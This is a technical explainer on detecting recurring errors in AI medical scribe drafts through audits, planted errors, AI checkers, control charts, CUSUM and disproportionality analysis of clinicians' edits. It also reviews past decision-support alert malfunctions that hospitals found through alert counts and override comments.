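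Undetected errors can spread because later notes, referrals and billing codes all draw on the signed note, as Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety*, a letter that was not peer reviewed. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested part of this by adding AI-written content to old hospital records. The added text mentioned unsupported diagnoses only as possibilities. Other language models included these diagnoses in their summaries, and standard quality measures didn't detect them.

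This spread also makes later edits harder to interpret. Suppose a doctor signs a note with a false aspirin allergy, and an AI scribe with access to the chart repeats it in the next draft. If another doctor deletes the allergy, the software that labels edits may classify the correction as ungrounded because the chart supports the draft.

### Evidence that review works

Regulators rely on clinicians to catch these errors. Fox and colleagues explain that in Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation is not considered a medical device because a clinician reviews the summary.

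Some evidence suggests that this trust is justified. In *For the record*, a review of research on scribes, O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) report that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. If these are shares of notes, review cleared about 88% of the affected notes, far better than the one-third of faults that the physicians in the portal simulation corrected.

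The figures appear to come from a 2018 study of dictated notes by Li Zhou and colleagues, in which professional transcriptionists corrected the software's text before the doctors signed it. The fall to 7.8% therefore reflects two rounds of review, the first by people whose job was to find mistakes. The errors also differed from those of a language model. The software transcribed dictation, and when it got a word wrong the sentence often stopped making sense, whereas a language model usually writes a sensible sentence even when the fact in it is wrong. The study shows that careful review can remove most errors from a note, but it is weak evidence of how many a doctor working alone at the end of a clinic removes from a fluent draft.

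In the 2025 survey behind *Ambient AI in primary care*, 32% of the 141 general practitioners who used a scribe said that they often or always saw errors in its drafts. They saw errors most in consultations that involved several people, a complex history or a language other than English. These reports show that c is above zero, but they can't include errors that the doctors missed.

Careful review also takes time. O'Kane and colleagues cite simulations in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. At 20 visits a day, that is an hour and a half, which would use up much of the time a scribe is supposed to save. The 14.9% of notes that UC Davis physicians left unedited may reflect good drafts, hurried reviews or a mixture, and only an independent check could show which.

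### Estimating the correction rate

An organisation can estimate c by comparing a sample of notes with the recordings. Suppose a hospital takes 600 visits at random, including those whose drafts nobody edited. A reviewer listens to each recording and lists the errors in the AI draft, without seeing the signed note. Only then does the reviewer check whether each error is still there. If the drafts contained 30 errors, and clinicians corrected 18 and left 12:

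c = 18 ÷ (18 + 12) = 60%

The reviewer should work from the unedited draft because edits reveal errors. A reviewer who sees that a doctor changed "50 mg" to "15 mg" will find that error but may miss the ones the doctor missed, and c will then be too high.

The same audit gives f. Suppose the hospital's software labelled 24 edits in these notes as corrections, and 18 match real errors. The other six are false corrections, so f is 6 ÷ 600, or 1%, and r is 24 ÷ 600, or 4%. The hospital can then turn the formula around to estimate the error rate from the log in later months:

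e = (r − f) ÷ c

If r later falls to 2.5% and c is still 60%, e is (2.5% − 1%) ÷ 0.6 = 2.5%, and the drafts have half as many errors as before. But if c has dropped to 30%, e is still 5%. The hospital has to repeat the audit, because with an old estimate of c it would miss this drop and wrongly conclude that the drafts had improved.

Thirty errors give only a rough estimate of the true correction rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. The range is wider if a few clinicians account for most of the errors. The hospital would need almost 400 errors in each audit to reliably detect a fall from 60% to 50%. Even 600 visits of 15 minutes each contain 150 hours of audio.

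An overall correction rate of 60% can also hide a much lower rate for one type of error. For example, clinicians might correct 9 of 10 wrong doses but only 9 of 20 omissions. The hospital could then use the log with some confidence to watch for wrong doses, but should expect to see fewer than half of the omissions.

The estimate is probably also too high, because reviewers are likely to miss the same subtle errors that clinicians missed. If the reviewer missed ten errors that were also left in the signed notes, the true rate is 18 out of 40, or 45%. The reviewer also needs the current guidelines to catch knowledge errors. Replies to patients have no recording, so the reviewer would have to rely on the message, the chart and the guidelines.

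### Random audits, planted errors and AI checkers

A random audit is the only one of these methods that measures real errors in ordinary work without choosing in advance what to look for. NHS England's guidance requires organisations that adopt scribes to audit their documentation continuously, according to Fox and colleagues. But random samples often miss rare faults. If ten of a month's 10,000 notes contain the methotrexate error, a sample of 600 has a 45% chance of including at least one of them. An audit is more useful for judging how far to trust the log.

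Planting errors gives a more precise figure for much less work. With 200 planted errors, the hospital would know c to within about seven percentage points, while a random audit would need some 4,000 notes to find that many errors. The result applies only to the kinds of error the hospital plants, and clinicians who know about the test may check more carefully than usual. Planting errors in real notes is also dangerous, because clinicians are expected to miss some. The software would have to remove every planted error as soon as the clinician signed, before anyone could act on it. Airports similarly project images of fake weapons onto baggage scanner screens, but a wrong dose accidentally left in a chart could hurt someone. Using invented patients in a training session is safer but less realistic.

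AI checkers are cheap enough to read every note. The model calls for the three-scribe audit cost about $530, or less than a dollar per note. In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) trained such a checker on planted errors. One model wrote correct texts and versions with deliberate errors of graded severity, a second model rated the severity, and the team kept the examples on which the two agreed. They then compared ten models with 12 physicians on 840 medical texts. Training raised the average F1 score for separating safe from unsafe texts from 66% to 83%. F1 penalises both missed errors and false alarms. On some of the texts, the best model did about as well as a single physician.

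AI checkers are much worse at detecting omissions than added or altered content. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the companion paper to the three-scribe audit, tested checkers on notes missing one known fact. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for missing content. Having the model list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note helped. The better version of this method caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. A hospital that relied on a checker alone would therefore miss many of the errors that clinicians also find hardest to see.

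A checker may also share the scribe's outdated knowledge, particularly if both use the same language model. Human reviewers aren't a firm standard for testing the checker, either. In one scribe vendor's unpublished study, cited by Fox and colleagues, clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%. Either the clinicians missed most of the errors or the automated reviewer raised many false alarms, and the two figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

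A hospital can get more from the same number of human reviews by using the checker to guide the sampling. Suppose the checker flags 800 of 10,000 drafts. Reviewers find errors in 40 of 100 flagged drafts and in four of 200 unflagged drafts. That suggests 320 faulty drafts among the flagged ones and 184 among the rest, or about 5% overall, from 300 reviews. By this estimate, the checker passed more than a third of the faulty drafts. The figure of 184 is uncertain, because four errors in 200 drafts is compatible with anything from about 70 to 460 faulty drafts among the unflagged ones. To estimate c, the hospital must also weight the results, since each unflagged draft in the sample represents 46 unflagged drafts and each flagged draft represents eight flagged ones.

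When the checker is used for measurement, clinicians should not see its results, because warnings would change how they read and the absence of a warning may reassure them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) gives some reason to expect such reassurance. It had 259 clinicians make treatment decisions about acute respiratory failure, and inaccurate AI predictions made their decisions worse. When the system withheld those predictions, the clinicians did better overall, but they failed to treat patients who needed treatment more often than when they worked without AI. If clinicians respond to an unflagged note as they did to a withheld prediction, a checker that misses nearly all omissions could make them less likely to notice that something is missing.

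## Finding a recurring error across many edits

An audit can measure what share of errors a hospital's clinicians correct, but someone still has to find the recurring errors in the log. This is hard because clinicians correct drafts every week, even when the software is working as usual. Twenty corrected doses in a week could be normal or the start of a fault, so the hospital needs to know how many to expect.

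### Choosing what to count

A recurring error is easier to find by counting one narrow type of edit, such as clinicians changing the dose of an anticoagulant (a drug that prevents blood clots) before signing, than by counting all corrections together. If clinicians make 3,000 medical corrections a week, the total will vary by about 50 from week to week by chance, which is enough to hide 20 extra wrong doses. Anticoagulant doses are worth tracking because a wrong one can cause a stroke or serious bleeding, and software can detect the edit from the text alone.

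The count should also be divided by the number of drafts in which the event could have occurred, which here means drafts that give a dose of an anticoagulant. Walker, Bacon and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data*, made a similar choice when they built automatic alerts for OpenPrescribing, a free website that tracks what English general practices prescribe. One of their 32 measures concerns desogestrel, a contraceptive pill sold as an expensive brand and a cheap generic. They divide branded desogestrel by all desogestrel instead of by the number of patients, so a practice doesn't stand out just because more of its patients take the pill.

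The hospital then needs a baseline, the rate of the event in ordinary weeks. Walker and colleagues use a practice's first 12 months. An AI scribe may change sooner than that, so a hospital might have to use only 20 weeks. If clinicians make 400 anticoagulant edits in 40,000 relevant drafts during those weeks, the baseline is 1%, or 20 edits per 2,000 drafts. Because the count varies by chance, the true average could be anywhere from about 18 to 22.

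A test for change can miss a fault that was already present during the baseline period. If a scribe has left out diagnoses since its first day, doctors may add them at a steady rate, so the test will find no change. To catch such faults, *Beyond Time Saved* suggests having clinicians write their own brief version of about 1 in 20 notes before they look at the draft, which can expose omissions they have stopped noticing.

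### Splitting the counts without splitting them too far

A fault that affects only one specialty can be hard to see in a hospital-wide total. Suppose cardiologists sign 200 of the 2,000 relevant drafts and normally make two of the 20 weekly edits. An update then causes eight more edits a week in cardiology and none elsewhere. The hospital's total rises from 20 to 28, which could easily happen by chance. Chance is very unlikely to explain cardiology's rise from two to ten.

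The same reasoning applies to sites and model versions, but the groups soon become too small. Ten specialties, five sites and two versions make 100 groups, averaging 20 drafts and 0.2 edits a week each. It is more practical to split the counts one way at a time, starting with the model version because it points most directly to a cause. If the vendor updates some sites before others, the hospital can also compare the two versions in the same week, so that flu season and staff holidays affect both.

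Splitting corrections by software version is less helpful for knowledge errors. When a guideline changes, the same patient may need a different answer. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) calls this a concept shift. Every version trained on the old guideline becomes outdated at once, even though the software hasn't changed. Corrections probably increase gradually as doctors learn of the new guideline, so the hospital should mark its date on the charts of corrections, along with the dates of software updates.

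Comparing hospitals with one another has a similar weakness. Walker and colleagues rank each practice against all the others before they look for change, which removes seasonal swings that affect everyone. It would also hide the methotrexate fault if the update reached every clinic at once and affected them equally, because their ranking wouldn't change. Finding shared faults therefore also requires comparison with the past.

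### A baseline for each clinician

A clinician who edits heavily can distort both a weekly count and an average edit distance, especially if that clinician also uses the scribe more than colleagues do. In the UC Davis pilot of 31 physicians, Taylor and colleagues counted between 10 and 809 notes per physician, and the busiest physician produced about 11% of the total.

Suppose 20 clinicians each sign 100 of the 2,000 relevant drafts each week. Nineteen of them change the anticoagulant dose in 0.5% of their drafts, and the twentieth does so in 10.5%. Together they make 20 edits a week, and the twentieth clinician makes more than half of them. If that doctor goes on holiday and colleagues see the patients, the expected count falls to 10. A fault that doubled the colleagues' corrections would bring it back to 20, and nobody watching the total would notice. If the doctor instead takes over a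 colleague's 100 drafts, the expected count rises to 30 although the software hasn't changed.

The hospital can avoid both mistakes by working out the expected count from whoever worked that week:

expected edits = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … + n₂₀p₂₀

Here n is the number of relevant drafts a clinician signed, and p is that clinician's usual rate of editing them. For someone who has just started, p could be the average for their specialty until there are enough notes to estimate their own rate.

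A personal baseline doesn't help when a clinician's habits change. If one doctor starts rewriting every "5 mg" as "5 mg twice daily", that doctor alone might add 15 edits in a week. One sleep specialist dominated the written comments on UCSF's scribe, and a log of edits can be just as lopsided. The simplest safeguard is to count each clinician at most once a week for the same event, and to calculate the baseline the same way. Another is to require matching edits from several people before raising an alarm. But a scribe that makes errors with one doctor's accent would also produce a cluster of edits from a single person, so a reviewer should check such clusters separately.

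### A weekly control chart

A control chart plots each week's count against limits that it should rarely cross if nothing has changed. For a count of rare, independent events, the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the average. With an average of 20 edits, the usual upper limit of three standard deviations ("three sigma") is:

20 + 3 × √20 ≈ 33.4

An alarm therefore goes off at 34 edits or more. In an ordinary week the chance of this is about 0.27%, so a single chart gives a false alarm about once every seven years.

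Suppose an update adds wrong anticoagulant doses to another 1% of the relevant drafts, or 20 a week. If clinicians correct all of them, the hospital can expect 40 edits a week, and the chance of an alarm in any given week is about 85%. If they correct only 30%, the other 14 wrong doses go into signed notes each week. The expected count falls to 26 edits (assuming clinicians correct the older kinds of error as often as before), and the weekly chance of an alarm falls to 7.5%. On average, the alarm would take 13 weeks, by which time clinicians would have signed nearly 190 wrong doses.

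If ten such hospitals pool their logs, they would expect 200 edits a week, with an upper limit of about 242. The same fault with the same 30% correction rate raises the expected count to 260, and the chance of an alarm in any one week rises from 7.5% to about 86%. A vendor that holds all the hospitals' edits could therefore detect the fault within a week or two, whereas a single hospital would probably need months.

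### Adding up small excesses

A three-sigma chart considers each week on its own, so it forgets that the last five weeks were all slightly high. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead:

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + x(t) − 20 − k)

Here x(t) is the number of edits in week t, 20 is the expected weekly number, and C starts at zero. An alarm goes off when C rises above a limit, h. The allowance k makes C drift downwards in ordinary weeks, and the "max" stops it from falling below zero, so a long quiet period can't cancel out later evidence of a fault.

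The best k depends on the size of the change that the hospital wants to find. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture slides, the amount to subtract each week from a count like this one is the difference between the two averages divided by the difference between their logarithms. For a rise from 20 to 26, that is 6 ÷ ln(26/20) ≈ 22.9, so k is about 2.9. With k = 3 and h = 22, eight invented weeks after an update might look like this:

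| Week | Corrected doses, x | x − 23 | Running total, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 29 | +6 | 7 |
| 3 | 22 | −1 | 6 |
| 4 | 31 | +8 | 14 |
| 5 | 27 | +4 | 18 |
| 6 | 20 | −3 | 15 |
| 7 | 30 | +7 | 22 |
| 8 | 26 | +3 | 25, alarm |

No week comes near 34, so the three-sigma chart never triggers an alert. The CUSUM also gives a rough start date for the change, which probably began just after C was last at zero. A reviewer could compare that date with the vendor's list of updates.

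Eight weeks is also about the average wait for a fault of this size. (The CUSUM waits below are approximations.)

| Situation | Expected edits a week | Average wait for an alarm, three-sigma chart | Average wait, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 20 | About 370 weeks | More than 1,000 weeks |
| 1% more drafts are wrong and clinicians correct 30% of the new errors | 26 | 13 weeks | 8 weeks |
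| 1% more drafts are wrong and clinicians correct all the new errors | 40 | Just over 1 week | 2 weeks |

The CUSUM detects the weaker signal sooner and gives fewer false alarms, while the three-sigma chart is slightly faster when the jump is large. Bourazas notes that people often run both. Even the faster warning isn't very early, since clinicians would sign about 110 wrong doses in eight weeks.

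The CUSUM is also sensitive to a wrong baseline, because a small error in the baseline adds up over time just as a small fault does. If the true average is 22 rather than 20, which a 20-week baseline can't rule out, false alarms come about every two years instead of every few decades. The settings also can't simply be copied from one hospital to another. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020) point out in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* that a hospital's volume, its patients' risks and the baseline failure rate all affect the results.

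### Comparing one drug with all the others

Charts track only events someone chose in advance. To screen every drug in the log at once, a hospital could borrow disproportionality analysis from drug-safety monitoring. Regulators collect reports of suspected side effects, but the reports don't show how many people took each drug, so researchers check whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug compared with reports about all other drugs.

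With an edit log, the same two-by-two table could compare corrections to text about methotrexate with corrections to text about other drugs.

| | Dose corrected | Something else corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methotrexate | a = 24 | b = 76 | 100 |
| All other drugs | c = 480 | d = 5,520 | 6,000 |

Doses make up 24% of the corrections for methotrexate and 8% for the other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio divides one share by the other, and the reporting odds ratio does the same with odds:

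PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 0.24 ÷ 0.08 = 3.0

ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) ≈ 3.6

The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 2.3 to 5.8. *Real-world study of adverse events associated with sodium zirconium cyclosilicate*, which concerns a drug for high potassium, uses typical criteria for a signal: at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 with a chi-squared value (from a test against chance) of at least 4, and an odds ratio whose interval lies entirely above 1. Methotrexate easily meets these criteria in this example.

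A high ratio may have a cause other than the update. For example, methotrexate doses may be hard to record, and the ratio may have been just as high before the update. *Exploring Connections Between Weight‐Loss Medications and Thyroid Cancer* stresses that the odds ratio measures neither absolute risk nor causation. Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, describe how the growing number of these analyses has led to misread results, unjustified alarm and real signals lost in noise. Screening an edit log this way could lead to the same problems.

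The method can also miss a fault that affects every drug. If the scribe starts dropping decimal points from all doses, the share of dose corrections rises for every drug and none stands out. A log that includes unedited drafts can help, because the hospital can then calculate how often clinicians correct each drug's dose per thousand drafts. Drug regulators usually can't calculate a rate like this for side effects. The two-by-two table is most useful for deciding which of several hundred drugs to examine first. Unlike a test for change, it can also find a fault that has existed since the first day.

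### Errors that nobody thought to count

Even a screen of every drug requires someone to decide that dose edits matter. Clustering groups similar edits without anyone first choosing which kind to look for. Jeong and colleagues clustered their Abridge edits in two ways, both using embeddings of descriptions of each clinician's probable intent.

One method, BERTopic, sorted the descriptions into clusters. The other used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to represent each embedding with a few features from a large set. The researchers could then interpret a feature by looking at the edits in which it was strongest. A language model summarized each cluster and feature. Jeong and colleagues used the results to design their categories of edits, not to look for faults in the scribe, so their work doesn't show how well clustering would find such faults.

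The largest clusters of edits may only concern billing or style, so a better way to find faults is to rank clusters by how fast they are growing or how unevenly they are split between model versions. If two versions produced similar numbers of drafts, a cluster with 40 edits to the new version's drafts and two to the old version's deserves attention, even if another cluster has 4,000 edits split evenly.

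Clustering has weaknesses that matter for drug errors. Embeddings may put "raised the dose" and "lowered the dose" close together, which would mix a fault that always doubles a dose with unrelated corrections. Ten methotrexate edits among tens of thousands may be too few to form a cluster. Rerunning the software with new data can also change the clusters, which makes it hard to tell whether one has grown. A sensible routine would be to use clustering to suggest an event to track, define it precisely, and then count it on a control chart. The chart should use later weeks, because the weeks that made the cluster stand out will naturally look unusual.

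### False alarms

A hospital that watches 50 events at ten sites has 500 charts, so it will get frequent false alarms even if each chart gives only one in several years. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from a software vendor, gives the standard chance of crossing one three-sigma limit as 0.135%, or about 0.7 false alarms a week across 500 charts. That figure assumes a normal distribution, but counts of rare events have a longer upper tail. At an average of 20 edits, the true chance is about twice as high, so the hospital would get about 1.3 false alarms a week, or 70 a year.

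Raising the limit would reduce false alarms but make real faults harder to catch. If each chart gave an alarm at 41 edits instead of 34, all 500 together would produce less than one false alarm a year. But the weekly chance of catching the fault from the update would fall from 85% to 46% when clinicians correct every error, and from 7.5% to 0.4% when they correct 30%. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, point to newer methods that control the share of alarms that are false across many monitors and adapt as results come in. However, they discuss tools that make predictions and deliberately leave out language models.

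These calculations also assume that each week's count is independent of the last, but a cautious temporary doctor may stay for a month and keep the count high. In an example from Bourazas, a CUSUM that should produce a false alarm every 200 observations produces one every 38 if each observation has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before.

A change in the mix of patients can also cause an alarm. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 weekly drafts concern warfarin, an anticoagulant whose dose doctors adjust often. Clinicians change the dose in 2.8% of those drafts and 0.8% of the others, for a total of 20 edits a week. If a new clinic opens and the number of warfarin drafts rises to 600 of the 2,000, the expected count rises to 28 even though the software is the same. Dividing by the number of relevant drafts doesn't correct for this, because that number hasn't changed. The hospital has to calculate the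 expected count separately for each group of drafts, as it does for each clinician.

*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* tracked a tool that predicts blood culture results in the emergency department, and found that the patients changed while the tool's performance did not. The tool's monthly performance stayed within the control limits, but the share of patients admitted to hospital did not. Separate charts for the patients and the tool made this easy to see.

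The software that labels the edits is another source of false alarms. If a language model decides which edits are corrections, an update to that model can suddenly change how many it counts. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem with AI models that grade clinical text. It recommends rerunning the model on a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled, and on a fresh sample in case the patients have changed.

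### What people have tried on real records

The closest real test of control charts used alerts rather than edits. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined how often 226 alert rules had fired over five years at Oregon Health and Science University. An expert identified 21 suspicious changes in the graphs. Four proved to be malfunctions, eight had ordinary explanations, and the team couldn't classify the other nine. Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four malfunctions. In one, an alert about the anticoagulant enoxaparin had been firing about 60 to 100 times a month, then fell to fewer than ten because a new drug list bypassed it.

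Control charts were usable for only 154 of the rules, since the others had no stable baseline. The charts flagged 62 rules, including 18 of the 19 that the expert had picked out. Kassakian and colleagues report this as a sensitivity of 95% and a positive predictive value of 29%. Both figures measure how well the charts agreed with the expert's judgment, not how well they found confirmed malfunctions. The 29% means that the expert saw nothing odd in most of the rules that the charts flagged. An alert that almost stops firing is also a much more obvious fault than a scribe getting one more dose in a hundred wrong.

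More elaborate methods have also worked on alerts. Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, evaluated six, including one that searches for the date when an average count changed. According to *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records*, all six identified known malfunctions. However, finding a known fault is easier than finding a new one.

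In November 2016, OpenPrescribing's CUSUM produced an average of 2.7 alerts per practice from prescribing data, or about 20,000 across England. Walker and colleagues judged that number suitable after informal testing with users, but had not yet formally assessed whether the alerts were useful.

Clustering is the only method described here with a known published trial on clinicians' real edits to AI drafts, and that trial was exploratory. There is no known published test of a control chart or a CUSUM on a log of these edits, and disproportionality analysis of edits also appears to be untested. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose a CUSUM, adjusted for patients' risks, to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI grader, but they haven't tested it. Vendors hold the largest logs and may run such tests privately.

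### Errors too rare to chart

Some errors are too rare and too dangerous to wait for a pattern. Suppose an AI scribe changes "stop" to "continue" for an anticoagulant in one of every 20,000 relevant drafts. At 2,000 such drafts a week, the error occurs about once every ten weeks. If clinicians correct 30% of these errors, a correction appears in the log about once every 33 weeks. The three-sigma limit for such a low average is below one, so a single edit would set off the alarm. The control chart therefore adds nothing to a rule that someone reads every such edit.

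For slightly more common errors, a simple threshold may be enough. *Automated detection of hospital outbreaks* describes a rule that raises an alert after three infections in two weeks on the same ward. A hospital could similarly investigate any three matching methotrexate corrections by different clinicians within a month. The number three is arbitrary, but the rule is easy to explain and would have caught the fault in the ten invented clinics.

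Even reading every edit can't prevent harm from errors signed before the first correction. If clinicians correct 30% of the reversed instructions, they will sign an average of 2.3 (0.7 ÷ 0.3) before the first correction appears in the log. This average depends only on the correction rate, so a larger log would bring the first correction sooner but would not reduce the number of wrong notes signed before it.

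## What overrides and written comments have exposed

Research on clinicians' edits to AI drafts is a few years old, but researchers have studied doctors' disagreements with older software for about two decades. Prescribing systems show alerts for problems such as drug interactions, and a doctor overrides an alert by dismissing it or acting against it. Some hospitals have found faulty alerts by studying these overrides and the comments doctors type with them. Unlike language models, alerts follow written rules, so this history is only a partial guide to AI drafts.

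### Why an override rate is hard to interpret

An override log typically lists the alert, the patient, the user, the time and the action, sometimes with a reason that the user picks from a menu or types. Many of the reasons are useless. According to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, clinicians in two Saudi Arabian hospitals overrode more than four million alerts. They gave no reason for 37.7% of them, and for another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which doesn't explain why they overrode the alert. They typed a reason for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC", presumably entered just to dismiss the alert.

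Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, cite a systematic review in which override rates for medication alerts ranged from 46% to 96% across studies. A high rate could mean that the alerts are bad or that tired doctors dismiss everything. The rate depends on three quantities:

override rate = w × a + (1 − w) × b

A high override rate can come from a faulty alert or from doctors who ignore good advice. Suppose one hospital's alert is wrong for the patient 85% of the time, and doctors override every wrong alert and a third of the right ones. The override rate is 90%. Now suppose a second hospital's alert is wrong only 20% of the time, but doctors override every wrong alert and 87.5% of the right ones. The rate is again 90%.

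Working conditions can also change how often clinicians override an alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an emergency department alert whose override rate depended on the number of patients and how ill they were.

Doctors may override an alert without disagreeing with it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it in 742 of 1,243 cases (59.6%). In 650 of those, the reason they chose was that they would first repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These doctors were postponing a decision, often sensibly, but a log without reasons would have recorded all 742 overrides as rejections.

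### Faults that nobody reported for years

The best-documented early faults were discovered without override comments. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four of them at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They estimated how many alerts were missing or extra by comparing the actual count with the count expected from normal periods.

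| Alert | Fault | How long it lasted | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's internal code changed, but the rule didn't | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 missing alerts | A researcher was demonstrating the system |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Somebody added two stray conditions to the rule | 850 days | 176,708 missing alerts | Researchers looked at graphs of alert counts |
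| All reminders | A software upgrade | About three days | 859,182 extra alerts | Users complained immediately |
| Antiplatelet drugs (such as aspirin) for heart disease | An outside drug-classification service failed | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users complained almost immediately |

Amiodarone treats irregular heartbeats but can damage the thyroid, so the hospital wanted patients taking it to have a thyroid test every year. After the drug's code changed, the alert for this test still appeared for existing patients, whose records kept the old code, but not for new ones. The number of alerts therefore fell slowly as existing patients stopped taking the drug. The lead-test rule failed for every child because two stray conditions, on sex and smoking status, had no values filled in and could not be met.

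Doctors quickly noticed the extra alerts after the upgrade, such as one recommending a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy. But no complaint exposed either of the faults that stopped alerts from appearing. An override log couldn't have exposed them, because doctors can override only the alerts they receive.

*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2017) describes 68 faults from 14 US sites. In 18 of the faults, an alert failed to appear. One site's alerts about imaging orders dropped from more than 1,000 a day to zero for four days. The site received no complaints, and an automated monitor caught the problem.

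Users reported 37 of the 68 faults, analysts found 17 by examining alert counts, and only five came from reading override comments. The last figure probably understates what comments can reveal, because many of the cases came from interviews and surveys, which collect faults somebody already knows about, and only one site supplied its comments for analysis.

Omissions in AI drafts are as easy to miss as alerts that don't appear. Edits reveal omissions somewhat better than overrides reveal missing alerts, because a clinician who notices an omission can add the missing fact, and the log will contain the addition.

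### "On carvedilol!!!!!!!"

The five faults in override comments were found by chance. A student reviewing overrides at Partners HealthCare, the hospital group that includes Brigham and Women's, noticed that some comments sounded angry. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then searched the group's comments systematically (*Cranky comments*, 2018).

They collected all the alerts that users saw between May 2015 and March 2017, except those for test patients. The alerts came from 282 rules, 120 of which had at least ten comments each, for a total of 36,369 comments. One reviewer read up to 50 comments per rule and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic, and a second reviewer checked the conclusions. They called a rule "broken" if at least one of its alerts contradicted its logic, and improvable if it only did not account for an important fact in a patient's chart.

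By these definitions, 62 rules were broken, 13 could be improved and 45 were sound. The 75 faulty rules make up 27% of all the rules in use. One bad alert was enough for a rule to count as faulty, so these rules were not necessarily wrong most of the time. The 27% is a minimum, because the reviewers didn't investigate the 162 rules with few or no comments.

Many comments pointed to the cause of the fault. One rule recommended a beta blocker, a heart drug, to patients who weren't taking one. Doctors replied "you are stupid" and "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" Carvedilol is a beta blocker, but the drug dictionary listed it under a separate class that the rule didn't include. Another rule warned about low potassium in patients on digoxin, another heart drug, and one doctor objected that the patient's level was a normal 4.3. The rule misfired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed"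 (the blood cells in the sample had burst) where the rule expected a number. After the repair, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474. But the repaired rule seems to have stopped reminding doctors about patients with no recent test, so some of the lost alerts may have been correct.

The carvedilol fault closely resembles a knowledge error in an AI draft. The rule relied on an incomplete reference source, so it gave the same bad advice for every patient on the drug, and doctors wrote the correction in the log. This is some of the best evidence that clinicians' disagreements can expose missing medical knowledge.

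### Finding the useful comments automatically

Few hospitals can investigate thousands of comments, so Aaron and colleagues tested three ways of ranking the 120 rules to put the faulty ones at the top.

The simplest ranking used the share of a rule's alerts that received a comment. A second used the share of its comments that contained words or punctuation from a hand-made list of signs of frustration. The third used a Naïve Bayes classifier, a simple program that learns from labelled examples. A reviewer took ten comments from each rule, 1,200 in all, and marked whether each was worth investigating. The program learned how often each word and pair of words appeared in the two groups. For a new comment, it calculates roughly this score for each group:

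score = share of all comments in the group × frequency of word 1 in the group × frequency of word 2 in the group × …

The program then assigns the comment to the group with the higher score. In an invented example, 30% of comments are worth investigating, and the word "already" appears in 6% of those and 1% of the rest, while "on" appears in 10% and 5%. A comment with both words scores 0.3 × 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.0018 for the group worth investigating and 0.7 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00035 for the rest, so the program marks it as worth investigating. The method is called "naïve" because it treats the words as independent.

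| Ranking method | Faulty rules among the top 20 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 12 or 13 expected | 0.5 |
| Share of alerts with a comment | 8 | 0.487 |
| List of frustrated words | 16 | 0.723 |
| Naïve Bayes classifier | 17 | 0.738 |

The area under the curve is the chance that a faulty rule ranks above a sound one. The number of comments did not help distinguish faulty rules from sound ones, perhaps because doctors also use the comment box to explain routine decisions about a patient. Edit distance has the same problem, since edits can also reflect routine decisions.

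The classifier required 1,200 labels but found only one more faulty rule in the top 20 than the word list did. The test also favored both methods, because the reviewers had decided which rules to investigate by reading the comments, and a program that picks out suspicious comments will naturally agree with them. Aaron and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings predict faults only indirectly. Their hospital group dropped the classifier and started sending its alert team a daily email of every new comment, with the frustrated ones highlighted.

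Aaron and colleagues don't report how long the faults had gone unnoticed. But their method can find a rule that has been wrong since its first day, which a chart of weekly counts would miss. More than half of the 68 faults in the 2017 collection had been present from the start.

### Later results from two hospital systems

*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (2022) reports that Partners, now called Mass General Brigham, was still reading its comments several years later, and that Vanderbilt University Medical Center had adopted a similar process. Between January 2019 and June 2022, users saw about 47 million alerts and wrote 623,270 override comments, or about 1.3 for every 100 alerts. Each alert also had a feedback link with smiling, neutral and frowning faces, but users sent only 2,639 comments through it.

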